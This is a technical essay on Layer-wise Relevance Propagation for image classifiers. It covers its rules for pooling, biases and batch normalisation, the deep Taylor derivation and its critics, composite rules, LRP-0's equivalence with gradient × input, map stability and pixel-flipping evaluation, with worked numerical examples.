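Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) warn in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that the αβ rule can reverse the sign of every relevance value in the map when the logit is negative. This matters when someone explains a class that the network has rejected.

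### Pooling, biases and batch normalisation

For max-pooling, most versions of LRP do the same as the gradient and send all the relevance to the position of the maximum. Montavon and colleagues instead divided relevance in proportion to the activations, so in a neighbourhood that holds 1, 5 and 2, the three positions get 1/8, 5/8 and 2/8 of the relevance. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply to it.

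In a network with biases, the pixel scores add up to the logit only approximately, because part of the score is assigned to the biases. If a unit has contributions of 6 and −4 and a bias of 2, its sum is 4. When its relevance is also 4, LRP-0 passes on 6 and −4, which add up to 2, and the other 2 is assigned to the bias. With a bias of −1, the sum would be 1. A relevance of 1 would still be passed on as 6 and −4, so the layer below would receive 1 too many.

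Papers treat this leak differently. Bach and colleagues suggested spreading the bias's share over the inputs if necessary. The 2015 formulas of Samek and colleagues leave the bias out of the denominator, so the inputs receive the full amount. Montavon and colleagues treated a positive bias as an extra unit that can hold relevance. Two programs described as LRP-0 may therefore produce different totals for the same network.

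Many newer networks use batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts the values in each feature map to keep training stable. After training, the scale and shift are fixed, so engineers can multiply the scale into the weights of the neighbouring layer and add the shift to its bias without changing the network's output. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe this merging as the usual preparation for LRP, which then only needs rules for ordinary layers, ReLUs and pooling. Some older networks include a step that evens out contrast between feature maps, which is harder to handle because it is not linear. Bach and colleagues approximated this step, and Montavon and colleagues skipped it when propagating relevance backward.

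### Deriving the z+ rule

Bach and colleagues had mostly chosen their rules because they worked. Montavon and colleagues, a group that included Bach, wanted a principle from which the rules would follow. They found one in the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value and slopes at that point:

$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde x) + \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}(\tilde x)\,(x_p - \tilde x_p)$$

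If $\tilde x$ is a root point, where $f(\tilde x) = 0$, the first term vanishes and the sum divides the whole score among the pixels. A good root would be the same image without the object. For a building detector, Montavon and colleagues imagine the image with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged.

Finding such roots for a whole network is slow and may fail. Bach and colleagues had also noted that a person may be unable to tell the nearest root from the original image, which makes the difference $x - \tilde x$ useless as an explanation. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the expansion to one unit at a time, which is simple enough to do by hand.

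To derive the z+ rule, we first write the relevance of unit $j$ as a function of the activations below it. Montavon and colleagues assume that it is the unit's own output multiplied by a positive constant $c_j$:

$$R_j = c_j \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

While the unit is active, the slope of this function with respect to $a_i$ is $c_j w_{ij}$. We then look for a root by starting at the actual activations $a$ and moving along some direction $v$, so that $\tilde a_i = a_i - t v_i$. The unit's sum reaches zero when

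$$t = \frac{\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j}{\sum_i v_i w_{ij}}$$

The portion for input $i$ is the slope times the distance moved, $c_j w_{ij}\, t v_i$. After we insert $t$, the constant disappears into $R_j$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_i v_i w_{ij}}\, R_j$$

Each choice of direction gives a rule. To get the z+ rule, we reduce each input with a positive weight in proportion to its activation and leave the others unchanged, so $v_i = a_i$ where $w_{ij} > 0$ and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere. If the bias is not positive, the path must reach a root, because the sum cannot be positive once all the positive contributions are gone. No activation becomes negative on the way, so every point on the path is a possible input to the layer.

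The unit $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ from the small network shows how much the redistribution of relevance depends on the direction. At the input (2, 1), its output is 1, and every point where the two inputs are equal is a root. Suppose the unit has a relevance of 1 to redistribute to its inputs.

| Rule | Direction $v$ | Root | Portion for $x_1$ | Portion for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
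| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (4, 1) | (2/3, 2/3) | 4/3 | −1/3 |
| z+ rule | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Bounded pixels, −1 to 3 | (3, −2) | (1.4, 1.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $w^2$ rule | (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The $w^2$ rule in the last row uses the nearest root and distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights. It suits inputs with unbounded values. LRP-ε also fits the scheme, but its reference point is short of the root, so the unit's output there is not zero. The ε term absorbs this remainder.

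Montavon and colleagues chose among the directions by looking at which inputs are possible. They recommend the z+ rule for ReLU activations and the bounded rule for pixels. But the range of the inputs isn't enough to determine the choice, because the root for LRP-0 is also a possible input. They choose the z+ rule over LRP-0 because they also require relevance to be positive as well as conserved, which they say assumes that the model is "devoid of contradictory evidence". This is a large concession, because Bach and colleagues designed the method to show evidence against a class as well as evidence for it. The derivation also doesn't cover α2β1, the setting that most clearly keeps negative evidence.

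To test the rules, Montavon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The bounded rule gave complete maps that lined up well with the digit, while sensitivity maps were patchy and marked the empty border of the image. The relevance totals also matched the network's output, as expected from the theory.

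The theory was less useful on large image networks. Montavon and colleagues found that the best settings of the older LRP rules varied between networks. For example, α2β1 worked well for one network but left too little relevance visible for another. Deep Taylor maps looked similar across networks, but they acknowledged that the older rules gave sharper maps and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. They had no explanation for this advantage and left it to future work.

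### Can the derivation justify any map?

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory offers much less support than its users believe. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only inside one linear region, where no unit switches on or off. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge this region. The roots must therefore stay close to the actual input, but one reason for expanding layer by layer was that useful roots are hard to find there.

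Their main argument depends on whether the root moves when the input changes slightly. If it doesn't, the procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root, and deep Taylor decomposition adds nothing to much simpler methods. If it does, the slope of its movement enters the calculation one layer further down, because the relevance there is the derivative of an expression that contains the root. The theory puts no limit on that slope, so someone could choose roots that produce any map without violating the theory.

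Sixt and Landgraf also checked whether the roots behind the usual rules lie in the right region. They built a network with three layers of ten units, random weights and no positive biases, and computed the roots for 1,000 random inputs. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.7 percent of the roots had the same gradient as the input, though the theory requires all of them to. In 13.85 percent of cases, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the score.

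This counterexample refutes a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how large the errors are in a trained image network, since the test network was untrained and had only ten inputs. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

The defence of the theory depends on the constant $c_j$. In a chapter that Sixt and Landgraf cite, Samek and colleagues argue that a unit's relevance is close to its activation times a constant. They show that under LRP-γ the relevance is the activation multiplied by a factor that depends on the activations only through two nested sums, so a change in one activation should have little effect on the factor. This is plausible for small changes, but the argument doesn't bound the error, and the root may be far from the actual activations. Sixt and Landgraf accept the constant only while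 the root stays in the same linear region, which the method does not guarantee.

The objection removes a theoretical reason to trust one map over another, so any rule has to be justified by experiments. It doesn't invalidate the rules themselves, because Bach and colleagues had defined LRP without Taylor expansions, and the z+ rule conserves relevance whether or not anyone can derive it.

### Different rules for different layers

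Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network. In deep networks, LRP-0 and LRP-ε gave grainy maps that were hard to read, while the αβ rule gave cleaner maps that hardly changed when users chose a different class to explain. By 2019, many users had therefore switched to a composite, which applies different rules to different layers. The usual composite uses LRP-ε or LRP-0 for the dense layers near the output, the αβ rule with α = 1 or 2 for the convolutional layers, and a special rule for the layer that takes the pixels as input.

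Samek and colleagues explain the recipe by what each layer does. The top layers compute a fairly simple function of a few abstract features, so LRP can follow their positive and negative contributions closely. Lower down, many convolutional layers are stacked, and each pixel's separate effect is difficult to identify. Samek and colleagues consider it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels in these layers, and favoring positive contributions encourages this.

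In the small network, a composite could use LRP-0 at the output and the z+ rule below it. The hidden units then get relevance 3 and −1, as before. Unit $h_1$ passes 2 to the first input and 1 to the second, while $h_2$ passes its −1 to the first input, the only one that activated it. Both inputs end up with 1. The composite keeps the negative relevance of $h_2$, which the z+ rule alone would have dropped, but loses the positive relevance that LRP-0 gave the second input for reducing $h_2$'s activation.

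For the pixel layer, people use either the bounded rule or the "flat" rule, which divides a unit's relevance equally among all its inputs and so doesn't distinguish which pixels in a patch mattered. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show that users can control the resolution of a map by extending the flat rule to higher layers. Their map of a tiger cat still shows fur patterns with the flat rule in the lowest layers, but only a coarse blob with the rule in all convolutional layers.

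Kohlbrenner and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the original LRP paper, were the first to measure whether composites improve on uniform rules. They used a trained VGG-16, a deep network with 138 million weights, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They also used a trained CaffeNet, which is shallower, on about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, many of which show several kinds of object. People had drawn a box around each object in both collections.

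The main measure starts with the fraction of positive relevance that falls inside the box. A small box captures less relevance by chance, so Kohlbrenner and colleagues multiply this fraction by the area of the image divided by the area of the box. A map that spreads relevance evenly scores 1. If half the positive relevance lies in a box that covers a quarter of the image, the score is 2.

| Method | VOC, weighted | VOC, fraction | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, fraction |
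|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat pixel rule | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| αβ rule throughout, α = 2 | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| αβ rule throughout, α = 1 | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Even spread | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

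(The published ImageNet results list the uniform αβ rule with α = 2 twice, with weighted scores of 1.797 and 1.702. The higher score probably belongs to a composite with α = 2 and no flat rule, which is otherwise missing.)

Composites did clearly better on the PASCAL photographs. The αβ rule did worst there, presumably because it marks every object in the picture, whichever class is being explained. On ImageNet, where LRP-0 did worst, the advantage of composites is much less certain. The best composite leads on the weighted measure, but the composite with α = 1 scores almost the same as the αβ rule with α = 2 applied to every layer. On the unweighted measure, guided backpropagation puts 71.0 percent of its relevance inside the bounding box and the best composite puts 71.4 percent. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' conclusion that composites clearly and consistently outperform the other methods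 is too strong for these ImageNet figures.

Relevance inside a box is also only a proxy for a correct explanation, because a network may rely on an object's surroundings. To test this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or its surroundings with the average colour and found that the logit fell more when they covered the object, especially a small one. This supports the measure on average, but a map that correctly marks the context a network used for a particular image would still score lower. The measure also ignores negative relevance, so it cannot show whether composites identify evidence against a class.

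Sixt and Landgraf accept that composites respond to the choice of class, but argue that this response is coarse. If the convolutional layers use the z+ rule and the last of them produces 8-by-8 maps, the layers above can only raise or lower the relevance in each cell of that grid. The fine detail inside a cell comes from the z+ rule, and the later convolutional layers have little influence on it. A composite map may therefore highlight the right region but be unreliable about the exact edges or textures.

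Researchers have also used composites outside photography. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020), a study of tissue images, used LRP-ε with ε = 1 in the dense layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. But a composite is not best for every network. For a model that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes, Samek and colleagues used the αβ rule with α = 1 in all the image-processing layers, because it had outperformed a composite in earlier tests. They suggest trying the same setting first on any unfamiliar ReLU network, since it leaves no parameter to choose.

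When the quality of a map can be measured, they recommend trying different combinations of rules and keeping the one that scores best. This is sensible for someone who wants a useful map, but it complicates comparisons between methods. The gradient has no settings to tune, so tuned LRP has an advantage over it unless the researchers choose the settings on one set of images and test them on another.

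## Why might relevance propagation give sharper maps than the gradient?

Samek and colleagues compared the three families in 2015, found the LRP maps less noisy than the sensitivity and deconvolution maps, and offered several explanations. Other researchers have since proved that the simplest form of LRP is the gradient multiplied by the image, so not all of these explanations can hold for every LRP rule.

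### The explanations from 2015

One explanation is that the gradient includes a factor at each ReLU that jumps between 0 and 1 when the unit's sum crosses zero. Samek and colleagues argue that this jump makes the gradient "strongly local". They expect it to highlight details that would make a given car look slightly more or less like a car, rather than all the features that make up the car. Deconvolution and LRP do not multiply by this factor, so they should capture more of the whole object.

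LRP may also give sharper maps because it keeps total relevance constant from layer to layer. Deconvolution has no such constraint, so a few large values can dominate the final map. LRP also uses both activations and weights when it passes relevance through a filter.

Finally, LRP keeps negative evidence. It sums the relevance scores of a pixel's three colour channels, while a sensitivity map takes the largest magnitude or the Euclidean length of the three partial derivatives. For the values 3, −2 and −1, the sum is 0, but the largest magnitude is 3 and the length is about 3.7. Random values of opposite sign can therefore cancel within a pixel in an LRP map, but not in a sensitivity map.

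All of this is plausible, but Samek and colleagues compared complete methods and did not vary these properties one at a time, so their experiment can't show which property made the difference.

### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found another reason why gradients might be noisy while studying why deep networks are hard to train. They built networks with random weights, a single number as input and output, and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, then computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, nearby inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, so the slope at one input gave almost no information about the slope at the next.

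To see why depth matters, we can write the gradient as a sum over all paths through active units, where each path contributes the product of its weights. When the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only to the extent that they activate the same paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the units in a layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both inputs. Half of the units active for one input are therefore also active for the other, and the correlation between the two gradients halves with every layer. After $L$ layers the correlation is $1/2^L$, which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

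Many newer networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If they also use batch normalisation, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a network of 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of about 0.1, or 0.7 if engineers also scale down what each layer adds. If shattering is the main cause of noisy sensitivity maps, these networks should have cleaner maps than plain networks of the same depth.

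It is unclear how much of this applies to heatmaps. The calculation covers fully connected networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. They also compared gradients at different inputs, whereas the noise in a heatmap consists of differences between neighbouring pixels of one image. Convolution may link the two, because a filter applies the same weights to neighbouring patches, which are often nearly identical. If a small change in input can change the gradient abruptly, so can a small change in position. This inference is reasonable, but the experiment with one-number inputs doesn't test it.

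### The simplest LRP rule is the gradient times the input

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, showed that LRP-0 gives the same map as gradient × input in networks with piecewise linear units such as ReLUs. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved it by induction later that year. The proof is short. Take a network with ReLUs, max-pooling and no biases, and set ε to zero. We want to show that the relevance of every unit is its activation times its gradient:

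$$R_i = a_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

This is true at the logit, where the relevance is $f$, the value of the unit is $f$ and the gradient is 1. Now suppose it is true for all units $j$ in one layer. LRP-0 gives unit $i$ in the layer below

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{s_j}\, a_j\, g_j$$

If unit $j$ is active, its activation $a_j$ equals its sum $s_j$, so the two cancel. If it is inactive, $a_j$ is zero and the unit passes nothing down. What remains is

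$$R_i = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, g_j = a_i\, g_i$$

because the sum over active units is exactly how backpropagation computes $g_i$. At a max-pooling layer, both methods send everything to the position of the maximum. The value at that position equals the pooled output, so the product of activation and gradient stays the same. Repeating these steps down to the image gives

$$R_p = x_p\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}$$

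The small network from the earlier sections confirms this. For the input (1, 2), its score is 5 and its gradient is (−1, 3), so gradient × input is (−1, 6). Under LRP-0, $h_1$ has a relevance of 3 and passes 1 to the first input and 2 to the second, while $h_3$ has a relevance of 2 and passes them −2 and 4. The totals for the two inputs are −1 and 6, the same as gradient × input.

For LRP-0, the proof undermines several of the explanations from 2015. The formula contains the activations of every layer, but each hidden activation cancels one step later, leaving only the pixel values. The hidden layers therefore affect the result only through which units are active, as they do for the gradient. Conservation is no advantage either, because gradient × input has it too. Doubling every pixel value in a network without biases doubles the score, and for such a function the products $x_p\,\partial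 f/\partial x_p$ always add up to $f(x)$. Gradient × input also keeps negative values, and LRP-0 has the gradient's on-off factor, although it isn't visible in the formula.

Conservation and the use of activations therefore cannot by themselves make an LRP map sharper than gradient × input. They could still make it sharper than the gradient alone, which is the comparison Samek and colleagues made. But then multiplying the ordinary gradient by the image might give much of the same benefit.

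### How much of the sharpness comes from the image?

Shrikumar and colleagues considered gradient × input a substantial improvement over the gradient's magnitude on small photographs. Ancona and colleagues agree that multiplying by the input often makes maps sharper, but say it is unclear how much of this sharpness comes from the photograph itself. Multiplying any map by an image with crisp edges will leave crisp edges in the map.

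Kindermans and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 200 units. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, with the empty background at 0, and they added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.8. Without noise, the LRP-0 map was very crisp, which they attribute partly to the zeros in the background, since these can't receive relevance. The map got worse as the noise increased. The sensitivity map had considerable background noise from the start, but it stayed fairly stable. It also marked the gaps in a handwritten 4 that would make it a 9 if filled, while LRP-0 gave almost no relevance to anything outside the digit.

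This was a preliminary study on a small network, but it shows that a map can be clean simply because the image is clean. Photographs are a harder test because their backgrounds are rarely exactly zero. Ancona and colleagues applied LRP-ε with a negligible ε, gradient × input and two related methods to Inception V3, a deep network for photographs. All four maps varied much more from pixel to pixel than maps made by occlusion. The methods were also poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the score. So neither multiplying by the image nor redistributing a fixed total was enough to remove the noise.

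### Biases and the reference point

LRP-0 still equals gradient × input in a network with biases, as long as $s_j$ in the denominator includes the bias. Kindermans and colleagues treat each bias as an extra input fixed at 1, which receives its own share of the relevance.

The equality fails if the denominator leaves out the bias, as in the formula that Samek and colleagues used. An active unit then multiplies what it would have passed down by $s_j/(s_j - b_j)$. For contributions of 6 and −4, this factor is 1/2 if the bias is −1, and 2 if the bias is 2. The factor is negative for a unit with contributions of 4 and −5 and a bias of 2, which has a sum of 1. If that unit's relevance is also 1, it passes down −4 and 5. These add up to 1, as they should, but the input that helped to activate the unit now looks like evidence against the class.

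The equality also depends on the activation function. Ancona and colleagues show that for a function $\varphi$, the gradient multiplies the signal by the slope $\varphi'(s)$, whereas LRP-0 uses the ratio $\varphi(s)/s$. For an active ReLU, both are 1. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with a value of 0.5 at zero, the ratio is about 50 at $s = 0.01$, but the slope is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε maps of sigmoid networks concentrated on a few features and were not meaningful. LRP doesn't need gradients, so it works with units that have no well-defined slope, which Samek and colleagues had presented as an advantage. In practice, it is safer to use LRP with functions that are zero at zero.

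Biases also make the choice of reference point matter. Gradient × input estimates how much the score would drop if each pixel were set to zero, so its implicit reference is an image of zeros. LRP's reference was originally a score of zero. The two agree in a network without biases, where an image of zeros gets a score of zero, but biases usually make them differ. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, point out that an object detector still produces boxes and class scores for an all-black picture. They argue that an explanation should start from a stated reference image and measure the change from the network's output for that image.

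The paper that introduced Integrated Gradients gives the example $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient × input gives $x$ no credit. LRP-0 assigns the whole score to the bias. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 1/2, by the distance of 2 and gives $x$ the full credit of 1.

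Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT in the same paper as their proof, and it computes this answer in one backward pass. It runs the network on both the image and a reference, then redistributes the difference in output in proportion to how much each unit changed. In the example, the hidden unit falls from 1 to 0, and DeepLIFT attributes this change to $x$ even though the unit is now inactive. Shrikumar and colleagues also trained a network to detect two patterns that had to occur together in a DNA sequence. DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, but gradient × input missed one of them.

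A different reference can thus recover evidence that the gradient misses, but it doesn't necessarily make the map less noisy. In a ReLU network without biases, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero give the same map as gradient × input. For Integrated Gradients, this is because dimming the whole image doesn't change which units are active, so the gradient is constant along the path. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports that Integrated Gradients maps are often noisy too, and discusses the noise in terms of shattered gradients. Sarpong and Commey treat the reference and the conservation rule as two separate choices behind an attribution, which seems right, since a user can change either without the other.

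### A unit on the verge of switching off

If LRP-0 has the same on-off factor as the gradient, any benefit of continuity must come from the other LRP rules. To see how, suppose a single unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$ and adds its output directly to the score, so its relevance equals its activation. We keep $a_1$ at 5 and raise $a_2$ from 3 to 5, so the sum $s = a_1 - a_2$ falls from 2 to 0. The table lists the relevance that $a_1$ and $a_2$ receive.

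| $a_2$ | $s$ | LRP-0 | LRP-ε, ε = 1 | α2β1 | z+ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5, −3 | 3.33, −2 | 4, −2 | 2, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 5, −4 | 2.5, −2 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 5, −4.9 | 0.45, −0.45 | 0.2, −0.1 | 0.1, 0 |
| 4.99 | 0.01 | 5, −4.99 | 0.05, −0.05 | 0.02, −0.01 | 0.01, 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under LRP-0, the unit's total relevance falls smoothly to zero, but the two portions it passes down do not. Just before the unit switches off, it adds only 0.01 to the score but passes down 5 and −4.99, and both portions then drop abruptly to zero. A large network may have many such units, and their large positive and negative portions need not cancel at each pixel. This would explain the grainy look of LRP-0 maps better than any failure of conservation, since the totals are correct throughout.

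Under the other rules, the portions fade along with the unit. We can find the reason by repeating the cancellation step from the proof. The activation $a_j$ in the numerator still equals $s_j$, but the denominator is now larger, so a factor remains:

| Rule | Factor at an active unit | Weights in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input and LRP-0 | 1 | All |
| LRP-ε | $\dfrac{s}{s + \varepsilon}$ | All |
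| z+ rule | $\dfrac{s}{s + n}$ | Positive only |
| LRP-γ | $\dfrac{s}{s + \gamma p}$ | All, with positive ones multiplied by $1 + \gamma$ |

For a unit without bias, $p$ is the sum of the positive contributions and $n$ is the total size of the negative ones. The factor for LRP-ε appears in Ancona and colleagues' published code, which replaces the slope of each activation function with its output divided by its input plus ε. The same algebra gives the factors for the z+ rule and LRP-γ.

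The gradient either passes or blocks the signal at each unit, whereas these factors can also weaken it. LRP-ε suppresses units whose sum is small compared with ε, while the z+ rule suppresses units whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, even when the sum is large. For example, a unit with contributions of 100 and −90 has a sum of 10, so its factor is 0.91 under LRP-ε with ε = 1 but only 0.1 under the z+ rule. The factors multiply along each path. If a path has a factor of 0.5 in each of ten layers, only about a thousandth of its signal is left, so paths through strongly active units dominate the map.

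Leaving the bias out of LRP-0's denominator has a similar effect when the bias is negative, because the factor $s/(s - b)$ becomes $s/(s + |b|)$. A program described as LRP-0 may therefore smooth its maps by accident.

The continuity explanation thus holds for the modified rules but not for LRP-0. Even the modified rules are not completely continuous if a max-pooling layer passes relevance only to the maximum, as in the 2015 comparison. When two neighbouring values are nearly equal, a tiny change can move all the relevance from one to the other. The relevance moves only a few positions, so the map may not look very different. Dividing relevance in proportion to the activations, as Montavon and colleagues did, avoids this jump.

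Another reason the z+ rule gives smooth maps is that it uses only positive weights. In the theory of shattered gradients, two inputs can have unrelated gradients because the products of weights along different paths have random signs and tend to cancel. Under the z+ rule, these products are all positive and can't cancel, so two similar images should get similar maps even if many of their active paths differ. But the rule also removes the negative evidence that Samek and colleagues counted among LRP's advantages. A map can be smooth because the rule discarded part of the network's calculation, and some critics think the sharpest-looking methods mostly redraw the image.

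### How stable are the maps?

In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) studied how much LRP maps vary between slightly altered copies of an image. This matters when averaging maps over such copies to reduce noise, because a more stable method needs fewer copies. Binder also co-wrote the original LRP paper.

Their theory starts with bounds on the size of the scores. If the backward pass starts with a relevance of 1, the z+ rule only ever divides it into portions that are not negative. Every pixel's score must then lie between 0 and 1, whatever the weights. The corresponding bound for the gradient contains the product of the sizes of all the layers' weights, which can be very large. For the αβ rule in a network of $n$ layers, the width of the range is at most

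$$2^{\,n-1}(1 + 2\beta)(1 + \beta)^{n-1} \qquad (\beta > 0)$$

This doesn't depend on the weights either. A similar bound holds for LRP-γ only if γ is large enough to limit the negative contributions.

A standard inequality gives a sufficient number of copies for a range of a given width. For the z+ rule, 185 copies are enough to bring a pixel's average within 0.1 of its expected value with 95 percent probability. For every method, the error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

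The bounds are too loose to be very useful in practice. If about 50,000 pixels share a total relevance of 1, the average share is 0.00002, and an error of 0.1 is 5,000 times larger. For α2β1 in a network of 16 layers, the permitted range is about three billion wide. The αβ rule does differ from the gradient in that its bounds don't depend on the weights, but these bounds don't show that LRP maps of photographs are stable.

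Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and made two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 copies of each, altered with either random noise or changes in colour and brightness. They averaged the maps in each set and measured the distance between the two averages. Without rescaling, the two averages were between about 50 and 78,000 times as far apart for the gradient methods as for the αβ rule. Much of this gap could come from the different scales of the maps, so they also rescaled each average to the same overall length.

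The table gives the results for 25 copies with random noise, after rescaling. Each number is the median distance for gradient × input divided by the median distance for the LRP rule, so a number above 1 means LRP was more stable.

| Network | z+ rule | α2β1 | LRP-γ, γ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 6.5 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 6.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

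The z+ rule was more stable than gradient × input on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2-S, and on Swin-V2-Tiny, a transformer, which relies on attention between parts of the image. This is what the analysis of a single unit would suggest. The α2β1 rule had a smaller advantage, and its ratio fell to between 0.9 and 1.3 when the images were changed in colour instead of by adding noise. On ResNet-50, α2β1 was no more stable than the squared gradient at 25 copies, but it was more stable at 100. On the transformer, LRP-γ was consistently less stable than the gradient methods.

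These figures support the idea that the z+ rule gives smoother results in real networks. They aren't evidence that its maps are more accurate, since a method that gave every image the same map would be perfectly stable. Binder and colleagues make no claim about which method is better overall.

### The gradient and the αβ rule as two games

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the gradient and the αβ rule as the results of two related games. Both games have two players, and play moves down from the output one layer at a time. The turn passes to the opponent at each negative weight. At each unit, the player whose turn it is can stop or continue. The best choice is to continue through active units and stop at inactive ones, which corresponds to the gradient's on-off factor.

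In the game for the gradient, play then moves to a random unit, with probabilities proportional to the sizes of the weights. To recover the gradient for a pixel, we count how often play arrives there on each player's turn and subtract one count from the other. We also have to scale each visit by the total size of the weights along the way, because the probabilities depend only on the weights' relative sizes.

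In the game for the αβ rule, the players choose their own route. They get a larger reward for following larger contributions, and also a reward for spreading their choices over several routes. At the standard setting, the best strategy is to choose each route with a probability proportional to its contribution. If two positive contributions are 6 and 3, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, the same shares as under the z+ rule. Positive and negative contributions form separate streams, weighted by α and β. The αβ map is the difference between the players' counts multiplied by the score $f(x)$.

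The ε term lets a player leave the game. With ε = 1, a player leaves with probability 1/10 at a unit whose contributions add up to 9, but with probability 10/11 at a unit whose contributions add up to 0.1. This fades weak units as the factor $s/(s + \varepsilon)$ does, except that here ε applies to the positive and negative streams separately.

In the game for the gradient, the image affects only which units the players stop at, and the weights determine the routes from there. In the game for the αβ rule, the activations also affect the routes. Samek and colleagues were therefore right that LRP can use more information about the image than the gradient does, but the extra information cancels out under LRP-0. The theorem also covers α2β1, which the deep Taylor derivation did not.

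The αβ map is not necessarily the correct one. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that a network does not determine which game to play, and that other games might give other insights. We can also adjust the players' reward for spreading their choices. Halving it makes the probabilities proportional to the squares of the contributions, so contributions of 6 and 3 get 4/5 and 1/5 instead of 2/3 and 1/3. The map becomes more concentrated, although neither the network nor the image has changed.

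## What did the first direct comparison find?

A smooth heatmap can still be wrong, so a fair comparison needs a test that doesn't depend on how the maps look. In 2015 Samek and colleagues destroyed parts of photographs one after another, following each heatmap's ranking, and recorded how quickly the network's score fell. LRP did best on all three image collections. All five researchers had also helped develop LRP, so the test's design deserves a close look.

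### Destroying an image in order of relevance

The idea came from a simpler experiment in the original LRP paper. Bach and colleagues scaled the pixels of handwritten digits from −1 (white) to 1 (black), then flipped their signs, starting with the most relevant pixels. The score for the true digit fell quickly, and a 3 turned into an 8. When they started with pixels of almost zero relevance, the score fell much more slowly. They tested only LRP, and acknowledged that digits gave it a mild advantage because classifiers learn them so well.

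It is less obvious how to erase a pixel in a photograph. Bach and colleagues noted that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road. Samek and colleagues therefore replaced small regions with random colours.

Their procedure is a removal test, also known as pixel flipping. It sorts the regions of an image by relevance, from $r_1$ (the highest) downward, and destroys them one after another. If $g$ is the operation that destroys a region, the image after $k$ steps is

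$$x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big), \qquad x^{(0)} = x$$

If the heatmap is right, the first steps should hurt the score most. Samek and colleagues measure this with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the score over all steps and all images:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big) \Big\rangle$$

Here $L$ is the number of regions destroyed, and the angle brackets stand for the average over images. Suppose an image has a score of 10, and two heatmaps rank the same three regions in opposite order.

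| Regions destroyed | Score, first map | Drop | Score, second map | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| AOPC | | 16/4 = 4 | | 12/4 = 3 |

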